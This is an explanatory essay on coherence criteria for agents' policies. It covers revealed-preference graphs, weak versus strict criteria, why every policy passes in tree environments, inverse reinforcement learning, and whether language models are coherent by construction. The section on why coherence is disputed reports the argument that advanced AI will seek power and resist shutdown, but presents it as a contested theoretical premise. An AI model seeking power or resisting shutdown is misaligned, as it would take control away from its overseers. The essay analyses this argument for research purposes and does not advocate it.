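# Coherence Criteria for Decision Policies, and When They Are Satisfied Trivially

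## What does it mean to call a policy coherent?

A coherence criterion is a condition on how an agent's choices, preferences or prices fit together. Such criteria are used by decision theorists, economists who study consumers, and researchers who study artificial agents. A familiar one forbids circular preferences, such as preferring onions to pineapple on a pizza, pineapple to mushrooms, and mushrooms to onions. It allows any preferences among the toppings that are not circular. In some environments, every possible way of behaving meets a given criterion, so an observer learns nothing about an agent by finding that the agent meets it.

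### States, policies and preferences

Suppose a delivery robot works in a building with two rooms, west and east, and two loading docks, X and Y. Each room has a door to each dock. A run begins when someone sets the robot down in one of the rooms and ends when the robot reaches a dock.

A *state* describes the situation at one moment in enough detail that the state and the robot's next move together determine what happens next. The building has four states: in the west room, in the east room, at dock X, and at dock Y. An *action* is a move the robot can make in a state, such as taking the door to X. The *horizon* is the number of moves before the run ends. It is one here, but would be longer if corridors separated the rooms from the docks. The *final state*, or *outcome*, is the dock where the run ends.

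A *policy* is a rule that gives the robot's action in every state it could be in, including states it never reaches. If a night's run starts in the west room, an observer sees only what the robot does there, but the policy also specifies what it would have done in the east room. With two rooms and a choice of two doors in each, there are four possible policies.

*Utility* is a number that represents how good an outcome is. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* describes it as a measure of how far an outcome is preferred, or preferable, to the alternatives. If chance plays a part, an act has an *expected utility*, which is the average of the utilities of its possible outcomes, weighted by probability. Nothing in the building is random, so plain utility is enough for now. *Reward* is a number assigned to individual steps along the way. For example,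 a point for arriving at dock X is utility over final states, while a point for each use of a left-hand door, wherever it leads, is reward. A policy is *optimal* for a utility function when, from every state, it leads to an outcome at least as good as any other reachable outcome.

Economists can describe an agent's preferences without looking inside the agent. If the robot could have ended at Y but ends at X, it has a *revealed preference* for X over Y. Gauthier, Malhotra and Troccoli Moretti (2026), in *A Frequentist Approach to Revealed Preference Analysis*, trace this approach to Paul Samuelson's work of 1938. A policy's *revealed-preference graph* has an arrow from X to Y for each revealed preference for X over Y. *A Simple Toy Coherence Theorem*, an essay posted in 2024, points out that an agent has revealed preferences even if it also has preferences of some richer sort, and that the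 two may differ.

### Three families of criteria

Some criteria require a policy to be optimal for at least one utility function. That function need not represent a sensible goal, and the observer need not know it beforehand.

Dynamic consistency requires an agent to choose, when the moment comes, what it planned or preferred beforehand. A gambler violates it if he pays a penny before a coin toss to swap one gamble for another, then pays a second penny to swap back after the coin lands.

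The remaining family of criteria applies to prices or trades and rules out a *sure loss*, which is a combination of accepted bets or trades that leaves the agent worse off however the world turns out. For example, a bookmaker might offer to buy or sell two tickets on a coin toss, one for 60 cents that pays $1 if the coin lands heads and one for 70 cents that pays $1 if it does not. A customer who sells him both collects $1.30 and later pays out $1, so the bookmaker loses 30 cents whichever way the coin lands. Philosophers call such a set of bets a Dutch book.

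The families of criteria overlap. The gambler with the coin, for example, has both changed his mind and lost two cents for nothing. But the families apply to different things, and satisfying one does not guarantee satisfying another. The philosopher Elliott Thornley, writing as EJT in *There are no coherence theorems* (2023), notes that Dutch book arguments restrict an agent's degrees of belief but not its preferences. A bookmaker whose prices allow no Dutch book could still have circular preferences among pizzas. A policy can also be optimal for no goal even when no trade or adversary is involved, as the robot example will show.

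### One choice, then two

Suppose we brick up the east room, so that the robot always starts in the west room and goes either to X or to Y. There are then two possible policies. If the robot goes to X, its policy is optimal under a utility function that assigns 1 to X and 0 to Y. If it goes to Y, its policy is optimal with those values swapped. A single choice between X and Y can never look inconsistent, because there is no other choice it could conflict with.

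Now open the east room again. Write u(X) and u(Y) for the utilities of the two docks.

| Dock from the west room | Dock from the east room | What optimality requires |
|---|---|---|
| X | X | u(X) ≥ u(Y) |
| Y | Y | u(Y) ≥ u(X) |
| X | Y | u(X) ≥ u(Y) and u(Y) ≥ u(X) |
| Y | X | u(Y) ≥ u(X) and u(X) ≥ u(Y) |

The robots in the last two rows pick a different dock depending on where they start, even though both docks are open to them each time. These choices are optimal only if u(X) = u(Y). X and Y are the only outcomes, so the utility function must be constant. Every policy is optimal under a constant utility function, including one that picks doors at random. The usual criteria exclude constant utility functions because otherwise every policy would pass the test.

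Two criteria for coherence differ in how they treat ties. A policy meets the *weak criterion* if some non-constant utility function over final states makes it optimal from every state. It meets the *strict criterion* if, under some utility function over final states, the outcome it reaches from each state is strictly better than every other outcome reachable from there. The essay *Coherence of Caches and Agents* makes a similar distinction between a rule that allows any choice between tied options and a rule that doesn't allow ties for a non-random policy.

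In the two-room building, the criteria agree that two policies pass and two fail. They disagree once we add a third room with one door to X and another to a new dock, Z. A robot that goes to X from the west room and to Y from the east still requires u(X) = u(Y), but u(Z) can be higher or lower than both. We can therefore choose u(Z) to fit whichever door the robot takes in the third room, and the utility function won't be constant. All eight policies now pass the weak criterion, so a larger building is not necessarily a harder test. The four policies that contain a flat reversal between X and Y still fail the strict criterion.

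### When a pass carries no information

A criterion is *vacuous* in an environment if every possible policy satisfies it there. The same criterion can be vacuous in one environment but not in another. For example, the weak criterion is vacuous in the three-room building, but at least one policy fails it in the two-room building.

A criterion's *chance pass rate* measures how close it is to being vacuous in a given environment. It is the share of all possible policies, or of all possible answer patterns, that satisfy the criterion there. With only the west room open, both possible policies pass, so the rate is 100 per cent and the criterion is vacuous. With both rooms open, two of the four possible policies pass. If there were ten rooms, each with a door to X and a door to Y, and no other docks, only 2 of 1,024 policies would pass, about 0.2 per cent, so a robot that passed would have shown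 that it goes to the same dock from every room.

Economists met this problem long ago when testing whether shoppers behave as if they were maximising a utility function. Beatty and Crawford (2011), in *How Demanding Is the Revealed Preference Approach to Demand?*, observe that when purchase data pass such a test, it is hard to know whether the result is a triumph for economic theory or a sign that "almost anything goes". According to Gauthier and colleagues, Beatty and Crawford's remedy is to compare the behaviours that fit the theory with all possible behaviours. Gauthier and colleagues compare a shopper observed ten times to a student who passes a ten-question multiple-choice exam by guessing at random.

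The chance pass rate assumes that every policy counts equally, though nobody supposes that real agents choose their policies at random. In 1962 Gary Becker considered consumers who choose at random on their budget lines, and in 1987 Stephen Bronars calculated how often tests would catch shoppers whose choices were uniformly random. Later work has also drawn the random choices from what people actually bought. The rate describes the test and does not give the probability that a particular agent passed by luck.

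A criterion can be empty for either of two reasons, and it is easy to repair one and leave the other in place.

One problem is that the criterion allows too many goals. If both rooms stay open and utility can depend on the route as well as the dock, "X from the west room" and "X from the east room" count as different outcomes. The robot that reverses itself is then optimal for a utility function that assigns 1 to "X from the west room" and "Y from the east room" and 0 to everything else. Every other robot is also optimal for some utility function chosen to fit its behavior. Rewards for single steps have the same effect, since one can always assign the reward to whatever the robot does. Limiting what utility may depend on fixes this, but the limit needs a justification. Parcels in the west room may in fact belong at X and parcels in the east room at Y. In that case the robot has made no mistake,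 and an observer who treats the two arrivals at X as the same outcome has described its job wrongly.

The other reason is that the environment offers no chance to fail. With the east room bricked up, both policies pass even if utility must attach to docks alone. Either could fail only if the observer declared in advance which dock is better, but that would test for a particular goal rather than for coherence. The fix here is to change the building. Larger environments can have the same defect. If only one path leads to each state, as in a *tree environment*, every policy passes however many decisions it contains, as a reader points out in a comment under *Coherence of Caches and Agents*.

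### Why coherence is in dispute

Much of the recent interest in these criteria comes from an argument about advanced artificial intelligence, which EJT sets out as follows. According to certain theorems, an agent that cannot be represented as maximising expected utility is liable to pursue *dominated* strategies. A strategy is dominated if some available alternative is better in at least one respect the agent cares about and worse in none. Sufficiently advanced agents will not pursue dominated strategies, so it should be possible to represent them as maximising expected utility. Those who accept this argument often add that such agents will probably seek power and resources and resist attempts to shut them down.

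The fullest popular case for the early steps is Eliezer Yudkowsky's *Coherent decisions imply consistent utilities* (2017). In one example, a pizza eater with circular tastes pays a penny to trade mushroom for pineapple, then trades pineapple for onion and onion for mushroom. He ends up with his original slice and one penny less. Yudkowsky notes that any consistent ranking of the toppings would avoid this loss, so the argument does not favour one ranking over another. He also calls his demonstrations intuitive arguments that a theorem ought to exist, not proofs.

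EJT rejects the first step of the argument. He argues that the theorems people usually cite either do not mention dominated strategies or assume part of what the argument needs. On his account, an agent can also lack a preference between two options without being indifferent between them. Such an agent does not maximise expected utility, but it can avoid dominated strategies if it never takes an option it likes less than one it has already turned down.

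A different objection is that the argument's conclusion may have no content, even if the whole argument is granted. *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior* (Grace, 2021) associates this objection with the AI safety researcher Rohin Shah. *What do coherence arguments imply about the behavior of advanced AI?*, from AI Impacts, points out that whatever an agent does, some utility function ranks that exact history of behaviour above every other. If the conclusion is true of every possible agent, including one that twitches at random, it cannot support any prediction about power or resources.

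*A Simple Toy Coherence Theorem* replies that coherence was always about utility over "some specific stuff", above all the state of the world well after the decision, rather than utility over anything at all. It proves that some policies fail under this restriction. This seems right, and it answers the charge that coherence is always trivial. But anyone who wants to use the argument still needs a reason to think that a capable agent cares mainly about later outcomes. They also need an environment in which a policy that served no such outcome would fail the criterion, and the bricked-up building shows that the restriction alone does not guarantee one.

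## If every policy is optimal for some reward, what can optimality test?

Researchers in *inverse reinforcement learning* try to infer from an agent's behaviour what reward it is maximising. They met the problem of empty tests early. Ng and Russell (2000), in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, call it "degeneracy", meaning that a large set of reward functions makes the observed policy optimal. Two constructions are especially troublesome because together they supply a reward function for any behaviour.

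### Two rewards that fit any behaviour

Both constructions use a *Markov decision process*, a standard model in which the current state and the agent's action determine the probabilities of the next state. The agent receives a reward at each step, and a discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less. A policy is optimal if no other policy has a higher expected total discounted reward from any state.

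A constant reward, such as zero at every step, makes every policy optimal, just as a constant utility function does. *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Amin and Singh, 2016) shows that a constant reward still fits after an observer has watched the agent in any number of environments. *Multi-Objective Constraint Inference using Inverse reinforcement learning* (2026) still cites the all-zero reward when explaining why the inference problem is ill-posed.

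Ng and Russell suggest choosing whichever fitting reward separates the observed policy as far as possible from other policies. This is a sensible way to guess an agent's goal if we already believe it has one, but it doesn't test whether the agent has a goal.

We can exclude constant rewards by decree, but this leaves the other construction untouched. Take any policy that does not choose at random, and pay the agent 1 whenever it does what the policy prescribes and 0 whenever it does anything else:

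R(s, a) = 1 if a is the policy's action in state s, and 0 otherwise.

A policy is optimal for a reward function that gives 1 when the agent takes the action the policy prescribes and 0 otherwise, because the policy then receives the maximum reward at every step. For example, a robot that spins on the spot in even-numbered rooms and turns left in odd-numbered ones is optimal for the reward function that gives 1 for doing exactly that.

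If runs can end, a reward of 1 for each action that follows the policy may not make the policy optimal. Suppose the policy sends a robot in the lobby straight out of the building, which ends the run, but makes a robot in the courtyard circle forever. A robot in the lobby earns 1 by leaving and nothing afterwards. If it disobeys and goes to the courtyard, it gives up that 1 but then earns 1 at every later step, so it earns more in total by disobeying unless it discounts the future heavily. A reward of −1 for each departure from the policy and 0 for each compliant action fixes this, because following the policy then earns 0 and no policy can earn more.

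### Shah's objection and Wentworth's reply

Rohin Shah's 2018 objection to coherence arguments uses this construction. He gave an action a utility of 1 if the policy would take it given the history so far, and 0 otherwise. Under this utility function, even a robot that constantly twitches maximises expected utility, though it doesn't seem to be pursuing anything.

Shah applied the same point to the theorem of von Neumann and Morgenstern, which derives expected utility from a few axioms about preferences between gambles. In a world without chance, most of those axioms have nothing to apply to, leaving only the requirement that preferences not be circular. Any behaviour satisfies that requirement if the agent ranks whole histories of the world. Shah accepted that the theorem could constrain behaviour more if the agent ranked snapshots of the world instead, but he saw no reason to assume that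 an AI system would have such preferences.

John Wentworth replies that coherence concerns utility over something specified in advance. He does not dispute the construction, only whether such a utility function should count. He and David Lorell compare coherence to a law of physics. Electric charges can produce any electric field if we can place them anywhere, but only some fields are possible in a region without charges. Likewise, a goal leaves a recognisable pattern only in behaviour at some distance from the things it directly rewards.

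Wentworth and Lorell think that people who say "everything maximises some utility function" usually misunderstand coherence, but they make an exception for Shah. Shah says he knew the point was misleading in isolation and used it to show that the coherence argument lacks a premise, that the agent cares about outcomes. Training might supply that premise, because developers who score a system on later results will tend to weed out policies that run in circles. Shah accepts that there are reasons of this sort, but they come from how people build agents and are not part of any coherence theorem.

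That leaves less disagreement than the exchange suggests. Wentworth claims only that if an agent optimises for final states, some identifiable policies are ruled out.

### Stored values that must agree

*Coherence of Caches and Agents* approaches this question through the example of a program that computes Fibonacci numbers, each of which is the sum of the two before it. The program runs much faster if it keeps its earlier results in a table, or *cache*. If the table lists the fourth number as 3, the fifth as 5 and the sixth as 11, at least one entry is wrong, because 3 and 5 make 8. We can detect the error from these three entries without checking the rest.

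The essay then describes a game. A player holds a whole number from 0 to 99 and has ten turns. On each turn she picks one of four operations:

- double the number if it is divisible by 5, and otherwise leave it alone;
- add 2;
- subtract 1;
- halve the number if it is even, and otherwise triple it and add 1.

An operation that would take her outside the range does nothing. Only the number she holds at the end earns points. To play well, she can keep a table of values, where the value of a number at a given turn is the best final score she can still reach from it.

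From 23 the player can get to 23, 25, 22 or 70, so the value of 23 with five turns left must equal the highest value among those four numbers with four turns left. Suppose the table gives those values as 40, 52, 38 and 61. The entry for 23 must then be 61. If the table has 75, we know it is wrong without knowing how the game awards points. The points enter the table only through the values at the end, and every earlier entry must satisfy the same condition whatever the player is trying to achieve. This condition is a form of the *Bellman equation* for the case where no points are awarded before the end.

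The check would no longer work if we allowed rewards along the way. For example, a reward of 14 for moving from 23 to 70 on that turn would make the entry of 75 correct. If we could choose these rewards freely, we could justify any table.

A system whose stored values break the condition can still choose optimally, so the essay's claim that such a system does not maximise any utility function over final states is slightly too strong. Suppose all the values are positive and someone doubles every entry for a single turn. The entries no longer match those for the next turn, but a player who picks the highest available value will make the same moves as before and reach the same score. It is therefore safer to test the choices themselves, by asking whether any coherent table would explain them.

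### The toy coherence theorem

Wentworth and Lorell answered this question for a simple setting in *A Simple Toy Coherence Theorem* (August 2024). The current state and the agent's action fully determine the next state. Each run ends at a fixed time T, and utility depends only on the state at T. The policy can depend on the time as well as the state, so the same room at two different times counts as two states.

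Write u(S) for the utility of ending in S, and V(S, t) for the best utility still reachable from state S at time t. We can compute V backwards from the end:

V(S, T) = u(S)

V(S, t) = the highest V(S′, t + 1) among the states S′ that the agent can reach from S in one step.

A policy is optimal exactly when it always moves to a next state with the highest V. This procedure is called *dynamic programming*, and the player in the number game would use it to fill in her table.

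By the theorem, some policies are optimal only if u is constant. For example, suppose the agent can move from any state to any other at every step, but its policy is always to stay where it is. If it starts in A, it ends in A when it could have ended in B, so optimality requires u(A) ≥ u(B). Starting in B likewise requires u(B) ≥ u(A). The same holds for every pair of states, so u must be constant. A small penalty for moving would also explain the agent's behaviour, but the setting excludes rewards for steps.

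Wentworth and Lorell's general proof considers two states, partway through a run, that both allow a move to A or to B at time t. If the policy moves to A from one state and to B from the other, both choices are optimal only if V(A, t) = V(B, t). These values are the utilities of the final states that the policy reaches from A and from B, so those final states must have equal utility. If one such pair of choices ties final state X to Y, and another ties Y to Z, all three have equal utility. If such ties connect every final state, u is constant.

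The revealed-preference graph gives a shorter proof of the full result. It has an arrow from X to Y whenever the policy ends in X but could have reached Y. Ending in X is then optimal only if X has at least as much utility as Y, so a policy is optimal from every state exactly when utility never rises along an arrow.

**A policy fails the weak criterion exactly when we can follow arrows from every outcome to every other.** If we can, every outcome must have at least as much utility as every other, so u is constant. If we can't, there is some outcome Y from which we can't reach every other outcome. Assign 0 to Y and to every outcome we can reach from it, and assign 1 to the rest. Any arrow from an outcome with utility 0 leads to an outcome we can also reach from Y, which therefore has utility 0 too. So utility never rises along an arrow and u is not constant, which means the policy passes.

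**The strict criterion fails exactly when the graph contains a directed cycle,** meaning a chain of arrows that returns to its starting point. Utility has to fall along every arrow, so a cycle would require an outcome to have lower utility than itself. If there is no cycle, we can set each outcome's utility to the number of arrows in the longest chain that starts there. An arrow from X to Y extends every chain from Y by one, so X gets a higher utility than Y.

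### Cookies, carrots and ties

*Coherence of Caches and Agents* applies both ways of treating ties to a circular case. Depending on what it starts with, an agent swaps a cookie for a carrot, a carrot for a pizza, or a pizza for a cookie, though it could have kept the item it had. The arrows run from carrot to cookie, from pizza to carrot, and from cookie to pizza.

Under the strict criterion, the carrot must be better than the cookie, the pizza better than the carrot, and the cookie better than the pizza. The cookie would then have to be better than itself, so the policy fails. Under the weak criterion, each "better than" becomes "at least as good as", so the three foods must have equal utility. If they are the only outcomes, the utility function is constant and the policy fails again.

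If we add a salad to the example, the policy passes the weak criterion, even though the agent still trades the other three foods in a circle. An agent that starts with the salad can keep it or swap it for a cookie, and an agent that starts with any other food can't get a salad. If the agent keeps the salad, we assign 1 to the salad and 0 to the other foods. If it swaps, we assign 0 to the salad and 1 to the others. The policy would fail only if the agent's choices led both from the salad to the foods in the circle and from those foods back to the salad.

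The gap between the criteria grows quickly with the size of the environment. Suppose an agent starts in one of n states and makes one move, which can end in any of the n states. There are nⁿ policies. A policy fails the weak criterion only if each of the n states is the end state for at least one starting state. This is true of n! policies, where n! is the number of ways to arrange n things in order. A policy passes the strict criterion only if every starting state leads to the same end state, so n policies pass.

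| States | Possible policies | Pass the weak criterion | Pass the strict criterion |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4 | 2 (50%) | 2 (50%) |
| 3 | 27 | 21 (78%) | 3 (11%) |
| 5 | 3,125 | 3,005 (96%) | 5 (0.16%) |
| 10 | 10 billion | 99.96% | 10 (one in a billion) |

Longer runs leave these percentages unchanged, because the policy's choices on the last move determine where it can ever end up.

With ten states, the weak criterion is nearly vacuous. An agent passes if there is even one state it never ends in, because we can say that it dislikes that state and is indifferent among the other nine. The strict criterion is too demanding. An agent that doesn't care whether it ends in X or Y, and goes to whichever is on its left, fails even though it loses nothing by its own standards. Neither criterion distinguishes real indifference from confusion, since both produce the same choices. Anyone using the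 strict criterion therefore needs some reason to think that the agent is not indifferent, and anyone using the weak criterion should check how many outcomes had to tie for the policy to pass.

### Policies that are nearly optimal

No real agent is exactly optimal, but Wentworth and Lorell say the theorem extends easily to approximate optimality. They are replying to critics who conclude that coherence theorems have no bearing on real agents. Suppose a policy always ends within ε of the best outcome it could have reached. An arrow from X to Y then implies u(X) ≥ u(Y) − ε. If the policy also chooses Y over X somewhere, the two utilities differ by at most ε.

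We have to fix the scale of the utilities, because otherwise we could shrink them until every difference was below ε. Let the worst state have utility 0 and the best have utility 1. The agent that always stays put has arrows in both directions between every pair of states, including the best and the worst, so ε must be at least 1 however we assign the utilities, which means the agent will sometimes make the worst possible choice.

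The circular eater does better. Each arrow allows a rise of up to ε, and the longest route between two of the foods has two arrows, so ε need only be one half. For example, we can assign 1 to the cookie, ½ to the carrot and 0 to the pizza. The agent then loses ½ when it swaps a cookie for a carrot, loses another ½ when it swaps the carrot for a pizza, and gains 1 when it swaps the pizza for a cookie. In a circle of 101 outcomes, ε need only be 0.01. A long circle of preferences is therefore much weaker evidence against approximate optimality than a direct reversal between two outcomes, although both fail the strict criterion.

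### Rewards for being in a state

Utility over final states is a severe restriction. A milder one allows rewards at every step but makes them depend only on the state, not on the action. This already excludes some policies. Amin and Singh state the relevant theorem, which they credit to Ng and Russell. A policy π is optimal for state rewards R exactly when, for every action a,

(P_π − P_a)(I − γP_π)⁻¹R ≥ 0.

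R is the list of rewards, one for each state. P_π is the table of probabilities of moving between states under the policy, P_a is the same table for an agent that always takes action a, and I is the identity matrix. The expression (I − γP_π)⁻¹R gives the value of each state to an agent that follows the policy from there on. The inequality therefore means that, in every state, the policy's action leads to at least as much value as action a would.

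Consider an environment with two states, in each of which the agent can stay or move to the other. Suppose its policy is always to swap. Write R₁ and R₂ for the rewards and V₁ and V₂ for the values under this policy. Then

V₁ = R₁ + γV₂ and V₂ = R₂ + γV₁, so V₁ − V₂ = (R₁ − R₂)/(1 + γ).

Always swapping states is optimal only if V₂ ≥ V₁, so that leaving state 1 is optimal, and V₁ ≥ V₂, so that leaving state 2 is optimal. The values must therefore be equal, and so must the rewards. If one state had a higher reward, the agent should stay there once it arrived. Always staying put also requires R₁ = R₂. Each of the other two policies goes to one state and stays there, which is optimal whenever that state's reward is at least as high as the other's. Two of the four policies are therefore optimal for some non-constant reward, whereas all four would be if rewards could depend on actions.

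Requiring a policy to be optimal for some state reward rules out little if each route has its own states. The robot that goes from the west room to dock X and from the east room to dock Y shows this if we put a separate corridor behind each of the four doors. If only the docks have utility, the robot still fails the test. If the corridors can have rewards, we can reward the robot for entering the two it uses, and it passes. The theorem can rule out behavior only in stretches of the environment where no rewards occur, and it can rule out more when there are more of these stretches.

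Watching the agent in several environments can also help. Suppose it heads for state 1 in the two-state environment but for state 2 in a variant where half its attempts to move fail. Each policy is optimal for some non-constant reward. But if the rewards are the same in both environments, both policies can be optimal only if R₁ ≥ R₂ and R₂ ≥ R₁, which leaves only constant rewards. Amin and Singh also combine observations from several environments, but they assume that the agent is optimal and try to identify its reward. They show that if an experimenter can choose any rules of movement between a fixed set of states, a small number of environments is enough to identify a non-constant reward, apart from its scale and zero point. Without assuming optimality, an experimenter can use the same method to discover that no non-constant reward makes the agent's policies optimal in every environment.

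### What the observer and the agent must know

All these tests require the observer to know the whole policy, but an observer often sees only a *trajectory*, the states and actions of a particular run. In Wentworth and Lorell's setting, a single run can never fail the test. If it ends in X, we can assign 1 to X and 0 to everything else, and assume that the agent would also have gone to X from any other state where it could. We can detect a reversal only if we know what the agent does from at least two starting points.

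Wentworth and Lorell's theorem requires the agent to know which state it is in, and they describe this as the main sense in which the theorem is a toy. They expect that randomness in the results of actions would be easy to add, though the arrows would then have to become comparisons of expected utility, because a choice would no longer lead to a single outcome. But uncertainty about the current state "completely destroys the proof". The value of an action then depends on what the agent believes, so V no longer makes sense as a function of the state alone. An agent might also act to leave itself information for later. Ideally, they add, a theorem would derive both the agent's probabilities and its utilities from its behaviour.

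The test gives the wrong result in the two-room building. Suppose the left-hand door leads to dock X in the west room but to dock Y in the east room, and the rooms look the same through the robot's camera. The robot's goal is to reach X, and by its estimate it is more likely than not in the west room, so it always goes left. It ends at X from the west room and at Y from the east room, so the graph has arrows in both directions. The robot therefore fails both criteria, even though it has a definite goal and has chosen the best policy available to it.

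## Why does every policy pass when the environment is a tree?

If utility depends only on the final state, an observer can't justify arbitrary behaviour by assigning rewards to individual steps. In a tree environment, this restriction rules out no policy, because only one path leads to each final state. An observer can work out every choice the agent made from the final state alone, so a utility function over final states can favour or penalise any of those choices.

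### Counting departures from the policy

Take any policy in a tree environment where nothing is random and every run ends. For each final state F, follow the one path that leads to it and count the *departures*, meaning the moves that go to a different next state from the one the policy would choose. Then let

u(F) = −(number of departures on the path to F).

The policy is optimal for this utility function from every state. Suppose the path to a state s contains d departures from the policy. If the agent follows the policy from s onwards, it adds no departures and ends with utility −d. To reach any other outcome, it must depart from the policy at least once after s, which gives it −d − 1 or less. The policy's outcome is therefore strictly better than every other outcome reachable from s. This holds even at states the policy would never enter, so every policy meets the strict criterion. If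 the agent has at least one real choice, u is not constant, so every policy meets the weak criterion too.

This utility function adds up a reward of −1 for each departure along a path. We could convert any other step rewards into a utility function over final states in the same way. In a tree, the final state determines the path and the path determines the total, so a ban on step rewards excludes nothing.

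A simpler utility function is enough for the weak criterion. It assigns 1 to the final state that the policy reaches from the start and 0 to every other final state. Following the policy from any state on its path leads to utility 1. From any state off that path, the agent cannot reach that final state, so every outcome still open has utility 0 and any choice is optimal.

Two forum comments on John Wentworth's essays make essentially this argument. A reader of *Coherence of Caches and Agents* considered an environment in which an agent can never return to a state and only one path connects any two states. The reader gave high values to the states along a policy's path and values near zero to the rest, and concluded that every policy is coherent there. Steven Byrnes made the same point under *A Simple Toy Coherence Theorem*. He thought the essay had failed to mention that its theorem is trivial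 when the agent always starts in the same place and the environment is a tree. In that case, any path the agent takes is the one it would take if it wanted to reach the state where the path ends.

Wentworth called this "technically correct" but doubted how much it matters for real agents. He said that no real agent could observe the entire state, as the theorem requires, if the state included every detail of low-level physics.

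### What chance changes

The proof still holds when events are random, provided that the final state reveals which actions the agent chose. Suppose each action leads at random to one of several next states, and no two actions can lead to the same next state. A departure is any action that differs from the policy's. An agent that follows the policy from s onwards adds no departures, whatever the random outcomes. An agent that departs with probability p loses at least p in expected utility. The policy is therefore strictly better than any alternative that has a positive probability of departing from it.

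If different actions can lead to the same state, the proof no longer applies. Suppose a robot can pull one of three levers. The first sends it to dock X, the second sends it to dock Y, and the third sends it to X or Y on the toss of a fair coin. This environment is not a tree, although a drawing of it may look like one, because the robot can reach each dock by two different levers. Always pulling the coin lever gives an expected utility equal to the average of u(X) and u(Y). That average is at least as high as both utilities only if they are equal, so a robot that always pulls the coin lever fails the weak criterion. If we count reaching the same dock by different levers as different outcomes, the environment becomes a tree and the robot passes.

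### Eight policies in three layouts

Suppose an agent starts in a hall and goes to a left room or a right room. The left room has doors to A and B, and the right room has doors to C and D. A policy specifies one choice in the hall and one in each room, so there are 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 policies. One of them goes left in the hall, chooses B in the left room, and would choose C in the right room.

| Final state | Path | Departures | Utility |
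|---|---|---|---|
| A | left, then A | 1 | −1 |
| B | left, then B | 0 | 0 |
| C | right, then C | 1 | −1 |
| D | right, then D | 2 | −2 |

From the hall, the policy reaches B, which has the highest utility of the four. In the left room, it chooses B (utility 0) over A (−1). In the right room, it would choose C (−1) over D (−2). The same method works for the other seven policies, so all eight pass.

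If both rooms instead lead to the same two docks, X and Y, there are still eight policies. Four choose the same dock in both rooms, and they pass if we give that dock the higher utility. The other four choose X in one room and Y in the other, and they fail both criteria, like the robots that reversed themselves in the two-room building.

If the rooms share only one dock, the criteria give different results for some policies. Let the left room lead to X or Y, and the right room to X or Z. Suppose the agent goes left and takes X, but would take Z if it were in the right room. In the hall it could have gone right and ended at Z, so ending at X reveals a preference for X over Z. Taking Z in the right room reveals the opposite preference. The policy therefore fails the strict criterion, as does its mirror image, which goes right and takes X but would take Y in the left room. Both pass the weak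 criterion, because under each policy there is one dock that the agent never chooses, and that dock can have a lower utility than the other two.

| Docks open from the left and right rooms | Pass the weak criterion | Pass the strict criterion |
|---|---|---|
| A or B; C or D | 8 of 8 | 8 of 8 |
| X or Y; X or Z | 8 of 8 | 6 of 8 |
| X or Y; X or Y | 4 of 8 | 4 of 8 |

Adding decisions to a tree doesn't make the test harder to pass. A tree with five two-way choices on every path has 31 decision points and more than two billion policies, and all of them pass.

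### Cycles, clocks and merging paths

A tree has no *directed cycles*, meaning routes that follow the arrows and return to a state the agent has already left. A cycle would give the agent more than one path to the same state, since it could go round once or twice. But many environments without directed cycles are not trees. In the layout where both rooms lead to X and Y, the agent only moves forward, from the hall to a room and then to a dock. Half the policies still fail, because paths through different rooms merge at the docks.

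Byrnes's condition is that there are no cycles "even if you ignore the arrow-heads". Without the arrowheads, we can trace a loop from the hall through the left room to X, then back through the right room to the hall. The loop exists because two paths from the hall merge at X.

Including the time in the state removes every directed cycle, since an agent can never return to an earlier time. The toy theorem uses states of this kind, and policies still fail in its setting. Suppose an agent in one of two rooms chooses ten times whether to stay or move to the other. There are 22 states, one for each room at each of 11 times. The agent can start in either room, so there are 2,048 possible runs, but they all end in one of two final states. Each state includes the room and the time but not how the agent got there, so the agent that always stays put still fails.

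When each state includes its full history, the environment becomes a tree. This is why the robot in the two-room building passes once "X from the west room" and "X from the east room" count as different outcomes. A reader of *A Simple Toy Coherence Theorem* notes that two choices can be the same choice only if paths merge, which never happens when states contain their own history.

A policy can fail only if some paths merge, since otherwise the tree proof applies. But even when paths merge, every policy may still pass. Suppose the agent can take either of two corridors, which both lead to a second hall with doors to X and Y. The agent makes its only choice between X and Y in that hall, so it can't choose X after one corridor and Y after the other. All four policies therefore pass the strict criterion. For a direct reversal, the agent must be able to reach the same two outcomes from two different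 states, and the routes it takes from those states must stay separate.

Whether every policy passes also depends on whether the agent chooses where it begins. In the layout where the left room leads to X or Y and the right room to X or Z, if we remove the hall and somebody else places the agent in a room, all four possible policies pass the strict criterion even though the rooms share dock X. The agent compares X with Y in one room and X with Z in the other, and no choice in one room conflicts with a choice in the other. The two failures in the table arise only because the choice in the hall adds a comparison across all three docks.

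### Judging only the run that happened

A weaker standard of coherence would require only that the choices the agent actually makes from its starting point be optimal for some utility function. A single run is always optimal for the utility function that assigns 1 to the outcome where it ends and 0 to every other outcome. So if there is one starting point and nothing is random, every policy meets this standard in every environment, whether or not paths merge.

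The agent that goes left and takes X would pass this standard, even though it would take Y if it were in the right room, which leads to the same two docks as the left. It never enters the right room, so its choice there doesn't count. We would discover the reversal only if we placed the agent in the right room.

If a coin toss decides which room the agent enters, both rooms lie on paths that it may actually take. There are then four policies, and the two that choose different docks in the two rooms fail even under the weaker standard. In a tree, no amount of randomness makes a policy fail, because the departure count explains the choices in every state the agent could be in.

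Byrnes argues that any path makes sense as the way to get where it leads. This is enough to show that every policy meets the weaker standard, even when the environment isn't a tree. In a tree, there is also only one path to the agent's goal. Where paths merge, an agent might have several equally good ways to reach its goal, and its choices in rooms it never visits could still contradict that goal.

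### Are language models coherent by construction?

The comment under *Coherence of Caches and Agents* applies the result to language models, which produce text one *token* (a word or piece of a word) at a time. In the standard description, this process is a tree. In *From r to Q* (2024), the state is the sequence of tokens so far, the action is the next token, and the next state is that sequence with the new token added to the end. *A First-Principles Derivation of LLM Policy Optimization* (2026) uses the same description. We can build a given sequence in only one way, by adding its tokens in order, so paths never merge. The commenter concludes that any language model is coherent, and calls this unsatisfying.

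*ShiQ* (2025) points out that the states also contain the time, since every sequence has a definite length. A model that can call an outside tool, such as a calculator, is still in a tree. According to *Enhancing Multi-Step Reasoning Abilities of Language Models through Direct Q-Function Optimization* (2024), the transitions remain deterministic if the tool introduces no randomness. If the tool's results are random, the sequence still records both the tokens the model chose and the tool's reply, so the version of the proof that allows for chance applies.

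Whether the commenter is right depends on how the model picks its tokens and on what we mean by optimal.

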